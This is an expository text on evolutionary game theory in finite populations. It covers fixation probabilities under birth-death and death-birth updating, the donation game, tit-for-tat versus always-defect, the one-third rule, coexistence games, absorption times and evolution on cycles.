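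Excluding the parent from birth-death updating changes the speed of the process but not the fixation probability, because it multiplies both λ_i and μ_i by N/(N − 1). Excluding the dead individual from death-birth updating does change the fixation probability, because it removes that individual's fitness from the total, and the amount removed depends on whether a mutant or a resident died. For N = 10 and r = 1.1, the fixation probability is 0.142 under death-birth updating with exclusion and 0.148 under the other three combinations of update order and exclusion.

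Moran's own model keeps this property when selection is added. As Ewens describes it, an individual dies first but still counts in the draw for its replacement, so the classic formula follows. For the same reason, imitation updating, which lets individuals keep their own place, had the same ratio of losses to gains as birth-death updating in the population of five. Its one-step probabilities were 4/5 of those under birth-death updating, which did not let offspring replace their parent.

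Excluding an individual from a draw matters only if selection acts on that draw. Kaveh and colleagues also consider mutants that reproduce at the same rate as everyone else but are d times as likely to die. Under death-birth updating, selection then acts on the first event, from which nobody is excluded, and ρ = (1 − d)/(1 − d^N), which is Moran's formula with r = 1/d. Moran's formula fails instead under birth-death updating, because the parent is excluded from the draw that decides who dies. The fixation probability then has no comparably simple form, and Kaveh and colleagues express it with a special function, the Lerch transcendent.

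Researchers disagree about whether the dead individual should compete to fill its own place. Sharma, Yagoobi and Traulsen (2023), in *Self-loops in evolutionary graph theory*, list the cap on the fixation probability of very fit mutants as one feature that can make death-birth updating unattractive as a model, and note that letting individuals replace themselves removes the cap. Hindersin and Traulsen write that the same proposal "seems illogical when we think of the death of individuals", though it makes sense for people who may keep their old strategy. The cap is realistic for organisms that die by accident, because even a mutant with an exceptional ability to reproduce can die before using it.

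### Large populations

If r is above 1, then r^(−N) and r^(−(N−1)) shrink to zero as N grows, and so does the 1/N in the death-birth formula. Both fixation probabilities therefore tend to

1 − 1/r

Once the powers of r are negligible, the gap between the two fixation probabilities is (1 − 1/r)/N, so death-birth updating lowers the mutant's fixation probability by a fraction 1/N. Svoboda and colleagues call the two rules "essentially identical on the unstructured population". That is fair for a population of a thousand but less so for one of ten, where the gap in the table is 4 per cent. On a cycle, the gap remains even in very large populations.

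The limit means that a mutant with a 10 per cent advantage still disappears ten times out of eleven, however large the population. This happens while the mutant is rare. In the infinite chain that Karlin and Taylor analyse, where the ratios are constant at 1/r, the probability of extinction from m mutants is r^(−m). For r = 1.1 this is 0.91 with one mutant but below 0.01 with fifty. A mutant with a 10 per cent disadvantage has almost no chance of fixation in a large population. At N = 100 the probability is about three in a million under either rule.

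N must be large enough that r^N is large, so a smaller advantage requires a larger N. With r = 1.01 and N = 100, r^N is only 2.7, and the fixation probability is about 0.016 under both rules. This is well above the limiting value of 0.0099, which is slightly below even the neutral probability of 0.01. With the same r and N = 1,000, r^N is about 21,000, and both formulas give 0.0099.

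## Cooperators and defectors in a well-mixed population

In a game, an individual's fitness changes with the number of cooperators, i. In a well-mixed population i still determines the probabilities of the next step, so the product formula still applies. Let f_i be the fitness of a cooperator and g_i the fitness of a defector when there are i cooperators. Nobody plays against themselves, so a cooperator meets i − 1 cooperators and N − i defectors, while a defector meets i cooperators and N − i − 1 defectors. With payoffs averaged over these meetings,

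f_i = 1 − w + w × ((i − 1) a_CC + (N − i) a_CD)/(N − 1)

g_i = 1 − w + w × (i a_DC + (N − i − 1) a_DD)/(N − 1)

These expressions hold for any two strategies, whatever we call them.

### The ratio under each rule

Under birth-death updating, everything but the two fitness values cancels, as it did with constant fitness:

q_i = g_i/f_i

Under death-birth updating, the one-step probabilities are those for constant fitness, with f_i in place of r and g_i in place of the residents' fitness of 1:

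λ_i = (N − i)/N × i f_i/(i f_i + (N − i − 1) g_i)

μ_i = i/N × (N − i) g_i/((i − 1) f_i + (N − i) g_i)

Dividing the second by the first gives

q_i = (g_i/f_i) × (i f_i + (N − i − 1) g_i)/((i − 1) f_i + (N − i) g_i)

The numerator of the large fraction is smaller than the denominator by g_i − f_i. If defectors are fitter, the fraction is below 1 and brings q_i closer to 1. Multiplying out shows that, if N is at least 3, q_i is still above 1 exactly when g_i is above f_i. So death-birth updating weakens selection at each i but doesn't reverse it. If one strategy is fitter at every i, its fixation probability is above 1/N under both rules, and closer to 1/N under death-birth updating.

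With constant fitness, the numerator for i mutants cancelled the denominator for i + 1, which gave a closed formula. Here, fitness changes when the number of cooperators goes from i to i + 1, so these terms don't cancel and we have to multiply the ratios out.

The formula also assumes that everyone plays before the death, so a dead cooperator's gifts still count towards the survivors' fitness. If the survivors instead play again among themselves before competing, we can count the population just after each death and get birth-death updating with N − 1 individuals, as we did for constant fitness. ρ_C is then (1 − 1/N) times the birth-death value for that smaller population.

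### The donation game with six individuals

In the donation game, a cooperator's average payoff is b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c and a defector's is bi/(N − 1). The cooperator is behind by

c + b/(N − 1)

whatever the value of i. The c is the cost of cooperating. The b/(N − 1) arises because a cooperator can't receive its own gift: every defector has i potential donors, and every cooperator has only i − 1. In a large population this second part is negligible, but among six individuals with b = 3 and c = 1 it adds 0.6 to a cost of 1.

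With w = 0.1, the fitness gap is therefore always 0.16. A lone cooperator has fitness 0.80 and the five defectors each have 0.96. When there are five cooperators, they each have fitness 1.04 and the lone defector has 1.20.

| Cooperators i | f_i | g_i | q_i, birth-death | Product so far | q_i, death-birth | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.200 | 1.200 | 1.160 | 1.160 |
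| 2 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 1.186 | 1.423 | 1.148 | 1.331 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.174 | 1.671 | 1.137 | 1.514 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 1.163 | 1.944 | 1.128 | 1.707 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.154 | 2.243 | 1.119 | 1.910 |

Adding 1 to the five products gives 9.480 for birth-death updating and 8.622 for death-birth updating. The fixation probabilities follow:

| | ρ_C | ρ_D | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 0.105 | 0.237 | 0.167 |
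| Death-birth | 0.116 | 0.222 | 0.167 |

Defectors do better than neutral mutants under both rules, and cooperators do worse. If the survivors played again after each death, ρ_C would be 0.112.

The ratios fall as i rises because the gap of 0.16 is a smaller share of a larger fitness. This pattern depends on how payoff translates into fitness. Traulsen and Hauert describe an alternative fitness function, e^(w × payoff), which is positive for every payoff and so removes the upper limit on w. A constant payoff gap then gives a constant fitness ratio, so the donation game becomes a case of constant fitness with r = e^(−0.16), or 0.852. The two closed formulas give ρ_C = 0.108 under birth-death updating and 0.118 under death-birth updating.

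No choice of b, c or w makes selection favor cooperators in a well-mixed population of three or more. Chumley and colleagues prove a general result that also covers processes in which a type's numbers can change by more than one at a time. If the expected change in a type's numbers is not negative in any mixed state and is positive in at least one, then the type's fixation probability from i individuals is above i/N. Defectors meet this condition at every selection intensity above zero.

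Helping others is a disadvantage even when it doesn't reduce the helper's own payoff. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, everyone receives 3 from a partner who plays A and 1 from a partner who plays B, so a player's own strategy doesn't affect its payoff. With fitness equal to total payoff, a lone A takes over with probability 1/(2N) under birth-death updating, and a lone B with probability 3/(2N). These values hold for every N, so a lone A always has half the neutral chance. As the population grows, each q_i gets closer to 1, but there are more of them to multiply. Taylor and colleagues relate this to spite, lowering the payoffs of others. Spite is most effective in small populations, where each opponent is a larger part of the competition.

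### Weak selection

For small w, the product formula simplifies enough to show which games favour a lone mutant. Let Δ_i be a cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's, so that f_i − g_i = wΔ_i. Every fitness is close to 1, and if we drop terms in w² and higher powers, the birth-death ratio becomes

q_i ≈ 1 − wΔ_i

Under death-birth updating, the extra fraction is 1 plus wΔ_i divided by the total fitness of N − 1 survivors, which is about N − 1. Multiplying the two gives

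q_i ≈ (1 − wΔ_i) × (1 + wΔ_i/(N − 1)) ≈ 1 − wΔ_i × (N − 2)/(N − 1)

To first order, death-birth updating acts like birth-death updating with w multiplied by (N − 2)/(N − 1), the same factor that appeared for a mutant with a slight constant advantage. This factor is positive for N of 3 or more, so it changes the size of the fixation probability's deviation from 1/N but not its direction. Zukewich and colleagues also find that in well-mixed populations the two rules have the same conditions for a strategy to beat a neutral mutant and differ only in the size of the deviation.

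To first order, a product of ratios is 1 minus the sum of the terms wΔ_i. The term wΔ_1 appears in all N − 1 products, wΔ_2 in all but one, and wΔ_(N−1) only in the last. Under birth-death updating, therefore,

1/ρ_C ≈ N − w × ((N − 1)Δ_1 + (N − 2)Δ_2 + … + Δ_(N−1))

In the donation game, Δ_i is always −(c + b/(N − 1)) and the weights add up to N(N − 1)/2, which leads to

ρ_C ≈ 1/N − w × ((N − 1)c + b)/(2N)

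For the six individuals, this gives a fixation probability of 0.100, compared with the exact value of 0.105. Multiplying w by 4/5 gives 0.113 for death-birth updating, where the exact value is 0.116.

For other games, ρ_C is above 1/N if the weighted sum of the Δ_i is positive. Both average payoffs are linear in i, so Δ_i is too, and its weighted average equals its value at the weighted average of i. With weights N − i, that average is

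(1 × (N − 1) + 2 × (N − 2) + … + (N − 1) × 1)/(N(N − 1)/2) = (N + 1)/3

So under weak selection, a lone C is more likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant exactly when the formula for Δ_i is positive at i = (N + 1)/3. This value needn't be a whole number, since it only marks a point on the line Δ_i = ui + v. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) writes the condition as (N + 1)u + 3v > 0 and extends it to other fitness functions and to a process in which pairs of individuals compare payoffs.

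Comparing ρ_C with ρ_D involves only the last product, which contains each Δ_i once. All weights are therefore equal and the average of i is N/2, so C has the higher fixation probability if it earns more than D when each strategy has half the population.

### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

Nowak and colleagues applied this analysis to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Always-defect never cooperates. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Over an average of n rounds, the total payoffs are

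| Payoff to the row player | meets tit-for-tat | meets always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3n | n − 1 |
| Always-defect | n + 4 | n |

Tit-for-tat loses only the first round to a defector and then defects as well. With more than two rounds, each strategy is the best reply to itself, which makes this a coordination game. In the theory of infinite populations, tit-for-tat then spreads only if its share of the population is already above a threshold

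x* = (a_DD − a_CD)/(a_CC − a_CD − a_DC + a_DD) = 1/(2n − 3)

where tit-for-tat takes the place of C and always-defect of D. Below x*, selection eliminates tit-for-tat. With ten rounds the threshold is 1/17, or about 6 per cent, which a single mutant in a large population can't reach by selection alone.

In a finite population, chance can carry it there. Writing out the condition that Δ_i is positive at i = (N + 1)/3, and clearing the fractions, gives the inequality that Nowak and colleagues published:

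(N − 2)a_CC + (2N − 1)a_CD > (N + 1)a_DC + (2N − 4)a_DD

For N = 2, it reduces to a_CD > a_DC. The two individuals only ever play each other, so the one with the higher payoff from that meeting has the advantage. Tit-for-tat can't satisfy this, because it always earns 5 less than its opponent. For larger N, inserting the payoffs gives

n > (6N + 3)/(2(N − 2))

Tit-for-tat needs more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four and 5.5 in a population of five. As the population grows, the minimum approaches 3. More rounds help because two tit-for-tat players earn more from each other, while the loss to a defector stays the same.

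### The one-third rule

When N is large, (N + 1)/3 individuals are a third of the population, and the inequality becomes

a_CC + 2a_CD > a_DC + 2a_DD

In a coordination game, C earns less than D when its share is below x* and more when its share is above x*, so it earns more at a share of 1/3 exactly when x* is below 1/3. Under weak selection, a lone mutant in a large population takes over with a probability above 1/N if the threshold for its strategy is below 1/3, a result called the one-third rule. For tit-for-tat, the threshold 1/(2n − 3) is below 1/3 when n is above 3, which agrees with the minimum number of rounds.

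The one third comes from the weights N − i. Without selection, the number of mutants follows a fair random walk if we ignore the steps that leave it unchanged. Starting from 1, this walk visits state i an average of 2(N − i)/N times before it ends. It visits low numbers most often because most mutants soon disappear, and the average number of mutants over all visits is (N + 1)/3. Weak selection barely alters the walk, so its effect on fixation depends on the payoff difference averaged over these visits. Traulsen and Hauert interpret this to mean that, during an invasion, mutants have on average a third of their interactions with other mutants and two thirds with residents.

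Traulsen and Hauert list the different outcomes of applying the rule to both strategies as x* falls. In the repeated game, these outcomes correspond to different values of n, the average number of rounds, which can be fractional.

| Average rounds | Threshold x* | Compared with 1/N | Higher fixation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.25 | above 2/3 | only always-defect above | always-defect |
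| 2.25 to 2.5 | 1/2 to 2/3 | both below | always-defect |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | both below | tit-for-tat |
| above 3 | below 1/3 | only tit-for-tat above | tit-for-tat |

The rule also holds when several mutants appear together, provided they are few compared with N. In Traulsen and Hauert's general expression for the fixation probability, starting with k mutants instead of one moves the decisive point from (N + 1)/3 to (N + k)/3, which is still about a third of the population. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* reaches the same result by treating the changing share of mutants as a continuous quantity with random noise.

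The rule also holds for many other processes. According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), researchers have derived it for several related birth-death chains and for Wright's model with games. Lessard and Ladret proved it for every process whose ancestral lines merge as in Kingman's coalescent, a standard model of ancestry in population genetics. But *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that there may be no similar rule if the population size fluctuates. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) reports a generalised condition for games with more than two players, but this condition is no longer explicitly connected to the position of the equilibrium.

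### The best population size

Tit-for-tat meets the weak-selection condition more easily as N grows. But Nowak and colleagues found that at a fixed selection intensity, Nρ, the fixation probability relative to that of a neutral mutant, first rises with N and then falls. The following values come from the product formula with ten rounds and the strongest possible selection, w = 1, where fitness equals payoff.

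| N | Rounds needed under weak selection | Nρ, birth-death | Nρ, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3.94 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 3.42 | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| 100 | 3.08 | 4.18 | 4.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.01 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Under birth-death updating, tit-for-tat does best at a population size of about N = 140, where it is 4.3 times as likely to take over as a neutral mutant. Above about N = 880, it no longer has an advantage over a neutral mutant. In very small populations, tit-for-tat does less well because cooperating in the first round helps one of only a few competitors. In very large populations, it must spread too far against selection. With N = 1,000, it must reach 60 individuals by chance before its payoff matches that of always-defect.

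The weak-selection approximation would have predicted success at N = 1,000, since ten rounds are far more than 3.01, but it fails there because small disadvantages accumulate over many steps. We replaced each product of ratios with a first-order expression, which is accurate only if the whole product stays close to 1. Traulsen and Hauert state this requirement as Nw being much smaller than 1. When Nw is much larger than 1, a strategy that is disadvantaged when rare has almost no chance of fixation, as the theory of infinite populations predicts. For values in between, *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* finds no universal counterpart of the one-third rule.

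The order of the two limits therefore matters. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, define both orders precisely. If w goes to zero first and N then grows, the one-third rule follows. If N grows first, a lone C beats the neutral benchmark only if a_CD is at least a_DD. Tit-for-tat never meets this condition, however many rounds are played, because n − 1 is less than n.

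Sample and Allen also show that the condition for ρ_C to exceed ρ_D is the same in both orders of limits. Apart from borderline cases, the strategy with the higher fixation probability is the risk-dominant one, which earns more against a partner equally likely to play either strategy. Tit-for-tat is risk-dominant if n is above 2.5. At N = 1,000 with ten rounds, it takes over less often than a neutral mutant, but the fixation probability of always-defect is lower than that of tit-for-tat by a factor of roughly 10^190. With rare and symmetric mutations, the population therefore spends almost all its time playing tit-for-tat.

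### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

An evolutionarily stable strategy resists mutants once everybody plays it. In the classical definition, for infinite populations, D is stable against C if a_DD > a_CD, or if a_DD = a_CD and a_DC > a_CC. Selection then acts against C players when they are a very small share of the population. The definition does not account for a mutant that survives by chance until its strategy becomes the better one.

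Nowak and colleagues proposed a definition for a population of size N with two requirements. Selection must oppose invasion, so a single C among D players must have the lower fitness:

(N − 1)a_CD < a_DC + (N − 2)a_DD

Selection must also oppose replacement, so ρ_C must be below 1/N. Under weak selection, this is the earlier inequality with its sign reversed:

(N − 2)a_CC + (2N − 1)a_CD < (N + 1)a_DC + (2N − 4)a_DD

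In a large population, the first requirement becomes a_CD < a_DD and, in a coordination game, the second becomes x* > 1/3. Classical stability is then necessary but not sufficient to meet both requirements, while in a small population it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

In the ten-round repeated game, both strategies are stable in the classical sense. Always-defect meets the first requirement, resistance to invasion, at every N, because a lone tit-for-tat player always earns less than the defectors around it. Under weak selection, always-defect fails the second requirement, resistance to replacement, when N is 4 or more, so it is stable only in populations of two or three. Tit-for-tat meets both requirements in every population of three or more.

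Nowak and colleagues also give an example in which D earns more than C against either opponent, so classical theory predicts that D will win. But only C is stable in populations of up to N = 17. Both strategies are stable from 18 to 21, and only D is stable from 22 onwards. The reversal in small populations comes from the same effect that penalised free help. An individual's strategy changes its competitors' payoffs, and this matters more when it has few competitors.

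A classically stable strategy can be surprisingly easy to replace. Suppose that fitness equals payoff, that D earns nothing from meeting C, and that two C players earn an enormous amount from each other. The lone C then needs only one companion, after which its strategy is almost certain to take over. In a large population, q_1 is about a_DD/a_CD and all later products are close to zero, so

ρ_C ≈ 1/(1 + a_DD/a_CD) = a_CD/(a_CD + a_DD)

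If a_CD is just below a_DD, this is close to one half. The result requires choosing the enormous payoff after fixing N. If the payoffs and w > 0 are fixed, Nowak and colleagues note that ρ_C tends to zero as N grows whenever a_DD > a_CD.

They require a stable strategy to pass both tests against each of the others separately when there are more than two strategies. These pairwise tests cover only populations with two strategies present at a time. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) calculates first-order fixation probabilities with three types present together, including in a coordination game.

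### From birth-death to death-birth updating

Nowak and colleagues derived their results for birth-death updating. To first order, death-birth updating only multiplies w by (N − 2)/(N − 1), so the finite-N inequality, the minimum numbers of rounds and the one-third rule stay the same for any population of three or more. The definition of stability also stays the same, because its first requirement compares fitness before anyone reproduces or dies. The exception is again N = 2, where fitness has no effect under death-birth updating.

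At higher selection intensities, the two updating rules can differ in whether selection favours a strategy. In a population of three, a strategy's fixation probability equals the neutral benchmark when 1 + q_1 + q_1 q_2 = 3. With w = 1, solving this equation for the number of rounds gives 14.9 under birth-death updating and 13.9 under death-birth updating, compared with 10.5 for both under weak selection. In a game of 14 rounds, selection therefore favours the fixation of tit-for-tat under death-birth updating but opposes it under birth-death updating.

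## A game in which each strategy does better when rare

In a coexistence game, whichever strategy is rare earns more than the common one, unlike in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where tit-for-tat and always-defect each do badly while rare. The standard example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which animals either fight over a resource or give way. A fighter does well among animals that give way, but among fighters it is better to give way and avoid injury. In an infinite population, selection then leads to a stable mixture of both strategies.

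Each strategy does better when rare in the example from Taylor and colleagues where both could beat the neutral benchmark. The payoffs are a_AA = 1.9, a_AB = 1.1, a_BA = 2 and a_BB = 1, and fitness equals payoff. A lone A earns 1.1 among Bs that earn about 1, and a lone B earns 2 among As that earn about 1.9. An infinite population settles at half A and half B.

### The verdict changes with population size

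Taylor and colleagues find that, under birth-death updating, both strategies beat the benchmark from N = 30 to 649, while only B does in smaller populations and only A in larger ones. These limits are approximate. Evaluating the formula directly gives a slightly wider range in which both do, from N = 26 to a few individuals above 650.

The shape of the products explains all three verdicts. Let i be the number of As and W_j the product q_1 q_2 ⋯ q_j, with W_0 = 1. With the average taken from W_0 to W_(N−1), the earlier formulas become

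Nρ_A = 1/(average of the W_j)

Nρ_B = W_(N−1)/(average of the W_j)

So A beats a neutral mutant if the average is below the first value, and B does if the average is below the last.

In this game, an A individual's total payoff minus a B individual's is 0.1 × (N − 9 − 2i). When N is above 11, A is fitter up to about i = (N − 9)/2, and B is fitter after that. The ratios q_i start below 1 and end above 1, so their products fall at first and then rise. If the products fall far enough, their average is below both the first and the last product, and both strategies have fixation probabilities above the neutral benchmark.

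| N | Average of the W_j | Last value | Nρ_A | Nρ_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.08 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 2.76 | 2.55 |
| 300 | 0.060 | 0.23 | 16.6 | 3.7 |
| 650 | 0.0186 | 0.0191 | 54 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.0115 | 0.0016 | 87 | 0.14 |

When the products fall and then rise in this way, the largest is at one end, so at least one strategy must have a higher fixation probability than a neutral mutant. In a coordination game the products rise and then fall, so the smallest is at one end and at least one strategy must have a lower fixation probability than a neutral mutant.

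The last product is close to 1.87 × e^(−0.00706N), which combines two effects. B gains because nobody plays against themselves, the same small-population effect that favoured defectors and free-riders earlier. This gives the factor 1.87, which does not grow with N. A gains because fixation depends on fitness ratios, and payoffs are higher when As are common. A's advantage of 0.1 when rare is 10 per cent of a resident's fitness, but its disadvantage of 0.1 when common is only 5 per cent. This second effect accumulates over more steps as N grows. It outweighs the first from N = 89, where ρ_A overtakes ρ_B, and by about N = 650 it has reduced ρ_B below the neutral benchmark.

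*Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* proves that this happens in almost every coexistence game. If the payoffs and w stay fixed while N grows, eventually only one strategy beats the benchmark. It is the strategy whose logarithm of fitness has the higher average, with all shares of A from 0 to 1 weighted equally. Only an exact tie between the two averages can prevent this.

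Taylor and colleagues give a quicker test that checks whether a_AA × a_AB exceeds a_BA × a_BB. It is correct here, since 2.09 is more than 2, but it fails for some other games. With payoffs of 1.5, 1.5, 4 and 0.5 in the same order, the test favors A because 2.25 is more than 2. But the average logarithms are 0.41 for A and 0.68 for B, so B wins in large populations and ρ_A shrinks exponentially as the population grows.

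### The expected time to absorption

The fixation probability doesn't show how long the population stays mixed. Let t_i be the expected number of steps until one strategy has taken over, starting from i As. The method is the one that gave the fixation probability, except that each step now adds 1 to the total:

t_i = 1 + λ_i t_(i+1) + (1 − λ_i − μ_i) t_i + μ_i t_(i−1)

with t_0 = t_N = 0. Write z_i = t_i − t_(i−1). Rearranging gives

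z_(i+1) = q_i z_i − 1/λ_i

The first difference, z_1, is t_1. Each later one is t_1 times a product of ratios, minus the accumulated 1/λ terms. All N differences add up to t_N − t_0 = 0, and solving for t_1 gives the formula that Traulsen and Hauert derive for any birth-death chain:

t_1 = ρ Σ_(k=1..N−1) Σ_(l=1..k) (1/λ_l) Π_(m=l+1..k) q_m

where a product with no factors equals 1. Steps in which nothing changes now count, because λ_l appears by itself and not only in a ratio. If every λ and μ is halved, ρ stays the same and t_1 doubles.

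For N = 2 the sums have a single term, so t_1 = ρ/λ_1. Since ρ = λ_1/(λ_1 + μ_1), this is 1/(λ_1 + μ_1), the average wait for the first change. Under death-birth updating one individual dies and the other's offspring replaces it, so λ_1 + μ_1 = 1 and the process takes exactly one step. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, by Antal and Scheuring, gives an average of two steps for N = 2 because its version of birth-death updating lets an offspring replace its own parent, which leaves the population unchanged in half the steps on average.

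The double sum is easier to interpret if we collect the terms that share the same l. The products of ratios are W_k/W_l, and ρ times the sum of W_k from k = l upwards is 1 − x_l, the probability that the As die out from l. Hence

t_1 = Σ_(l=1..N−1) (1 − x_l)/(λ_l W_l)

Each term is the average number of steps that the population spends with exactly l As. For a neutral mutant the term is (N − 1)/l, under either death-birth updating or birth-death updating with the parent excluded. The total is (N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), or 513 steps for N = 100.

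### Why the time grows exponentially

The W_l in the denominator is the product that dips in a coexistence game. The deeper the dip, the longer the population stays near the mixture. Applying the formula to the example, again under birth-death updating with the parent excluded, gives these averages:

| N | Steps from one A | Steps from one neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73 | 67 |
| 100 | 1,230 | 513 |
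| 300 | 57,000 | 1,880 |
| 650 | 14 million | 4,580 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 billion | 7,480 |

To leave the mixture, the population must move against selection all the way to one end. At every level on the way, the ratio favours turning back. The number of levels is proportional to N, so the product of these ratios grows exponentially with N. *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Zhou and Qian, 2011) describes this as a landscape with a single valley, where the height is in effect the logarithm of W_j, divided by N. With N = 1,000, the product is about 1.5 million times larger at the top of the slope towards all A than at the bottom of the valley, and about 900 million times larger at the top of the slope towards all B. The population therefore almost always leaves on the A side, and the height of that slope determines both the winner and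 the waiting time.

Antal and Scheuring study how long a mutant takes to reach fixation, given that it does. In a coexistence game, this time grows roughly as √N·cᴺ, where the constant c depends on the payoffs. For the game here, c is 1.014, so cᴺ doubles with every 50 extra individuals. In one of their examples, with payoffs of 1, 4, 3 and 1, c is 1.22 and cᴺ doubles with every three to four extra individuals. For games with at least one classically stable strategy, the time grows only as N log N.

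They also prove that this time is the same for a successful A as for a successful B, however different the two fixation probabilities are. We can see why from the reversed histories used earlier to explain the ratio ρ_C/ρ_D, since a history and its reversal have the same length.

Antal and Scheuring's published examples use birth-death updating, but their formulas also apply to the death-birth λ_i and μ_i. At each i, the ratio λ_i/μ_i differs between the two rules by a fraction of order 1/N. Over N levels, these differences change the expected time by a roughly constant factor but don't change its exponential growth rate. In the example, death-birth updating shortens the expected time in large populations by only about 1 per cent.

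Coexistence doesn't slow fixation in every case. As a_AA in Antal and Scheuring's example rises towards 3, where coexistence ends, small populations can reach fixation faster than under neutrality, and fixation time grows exponentially only at larger N. *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012) reports a coexistence game among 30 individuals in which stronger selection first shortens the time to fixation and then makes it diverge. The exponential law also depends on everyone meeting everyone. On a cycle under death-birth updating, *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (2017) reports fixation times of order N³ for a coexistence game. Long-lived mixtures can have other causes, such as segregated rich and poor environments (*Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes*, 2026).

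### What "selection favours fixation" still means

The average of 2.3 billion steps at N = 1,000 combines two outcomes. In about 91 per cent of cases, the lone A's lineage dies out early, while As are still few. In the rest, the population reaches the mixture, which lasts about 27 billion steps on average, or 27 million generations of N steps each. The duration is unpredictable. How the population reached the mixture soon no longer affects its behaviour, so its chance of leaving hardly changes from one generation to the next. Traulsen and Hauert describe the distribution of times as very broad.

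A's fixation probability of 0.087 is almost entirely its chance of getting through the early stage. As N grows, this probability approaches 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.091, the same limit as for a mutant with a constant fitness of 1.1. A's disadvantage when common does not affect this limit, but it is why fixation takes so long.

The fixation probability is more misleading for B. A lone B among 999 As has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching the mixture, and its descendants then make up around half the population for millions of generations. But its fixation probability is 0.00014, well below 1/N, so by the usual definition selection opposes the fixation of B. This is correct, but no one would observe fixation in most real populations. For this reason, Traulsen and Hauert call fixation probabilities "only of limited interest" in such games.

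Calculating x_i for every starting number sometimes reveals the mixture. At N = 300, the probability that the population ends up all A is 0.71 if it starts with 90 As and 0.73 if it starts with 210. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, interpret such a plateau as a sign that the population's composition stops depending on its starting point before either strategy wins. But at N = 1,000 the plateau is at 0.997, much like the result for a strategy that is always fitter. Chalub and Souza show that when selection weakens slowly as N grows, fixation probabilities in large populations reveal only some of the stable mixtures that infinite-population theory predicts.

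Comparing ρ_A with ρ_B indicates which strategy prevails in the long run only if one mutant's fate is settled before the next mutant appears. In the example with 1,000 individuals, this requires mutations to be much rarer than one in 27 billion births. Otherwise new mutants arrive while A and B still coexist, and they may play a third strategy. In *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026) study this possibility in the Hawk-Dove game. They find that a single mutant that randomises between fighting and giving way, in the proportions of the stable mixture, can take over a population of pure Hawks and Doves, with probability of order 1/N.

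## Cooperators and defectors on a cycle

On a cycle, each individual plays only with its two neighbours, and under death-birth updating only those neighbours compete to replace it when it dies. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary games on cycles*, showed that selection can favour cooperators in this setting, which it never does in a well-mixed population of three or more. They could use the product formula because the number of mutants still determines the probabilities of the next step.

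### Why the mutants form one block

Suppose that a single mutant appears on the cycle. Under death-birth updating, a neighbour's offspring replaces each individual that dies, so the number of mutants can change only where mutants and residents meet. If a mutant at the end of a block of mutants dies, a resident's offspring may replace it, and the block shrinks by one. If a resident next to the block dies, a mutant's offspring may replace it, and the block grows by one. The mutants therefore form one unbroken block until they die out or take over.

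Blocks of i mutants differ only in their position on the cycle, which does not matter, so each i has a single λ_i and a single μ_i, unlike in the line of three individuals. The argument also holds for birth-death and imitation updating, because both place each newcomer next to an individual of its own type or leave the site unchanged.

The fixation probability on a cycle depends on where the mutants start. On a cycle of four, two adjacent mutants of fitness r have q_2 = 1/r. If mutants and residents alternate, each individual has two neighbours of the other type, so every death changes the number of mutants and q_2 = 1 for any r. The formula for x_i on a cycle therefore applies only when the i mutants start side by side.

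### A mutant with constant fitness

Let a mutant have fitness r and a resident fitness 1. When there are at least two of each, one of the two residents next to the block dies with probability 2/N, and a mutant and a resident then compete for the place. One of the two mutants at the ends of the block also dies with probability 2/N, and again a mutant and a resident compete. Hence

λ_i = 2/N × r/(r + 1)

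μ_i = 2/N × 1/(r + 1)

and q_i = 1/r. The first and last ratios are different. A lone mutant has no mutant neighbour, so if it dies a resident always replaces it, and μ_1 = 1/N. In the same way, a mutant always replaces the last resident, and λ_(N−1) = 1/N. This gives

q_1 = (r + 1)/(2r)

q_(N−1) = 2/(r + 1)

The first ratio is halfway between 1/r and 1, its value without selection. High fitness helps a lone mutant win a neighbouring place but doesn't make it less likely to lose its own.

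The product of the first j ratios is (r + 1)/(2r) × r^(−(j−1)) for j up to N − 2, and the product of all N − 1 is r^(−(N−2)). Adding them up gives the formula that Kaveh and colleagues also derive:

ρ = 2(r − 1)/(3r − 1 + (r − 3) r^(−(N−2)))

If r is above 1, the last term in the denominator vanishes as N grows, and the fixation probability tends to 2(r − 1)/(3r − 1). In a large well-mixed population it tends to 1 − 1/r under either rule.

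| r | Well-mixed, 1 − 1/r | Cycle under death-birth, 2(r − 1)/(3r − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.091 | 0.087 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.621 |
| r → ∞ | 1 | 0.667 |

The last row again shows that a very fit mutant's fixation probability is capped, because a mutant with two neighbours dies before either of them with probability 1/3, however large the cycle.

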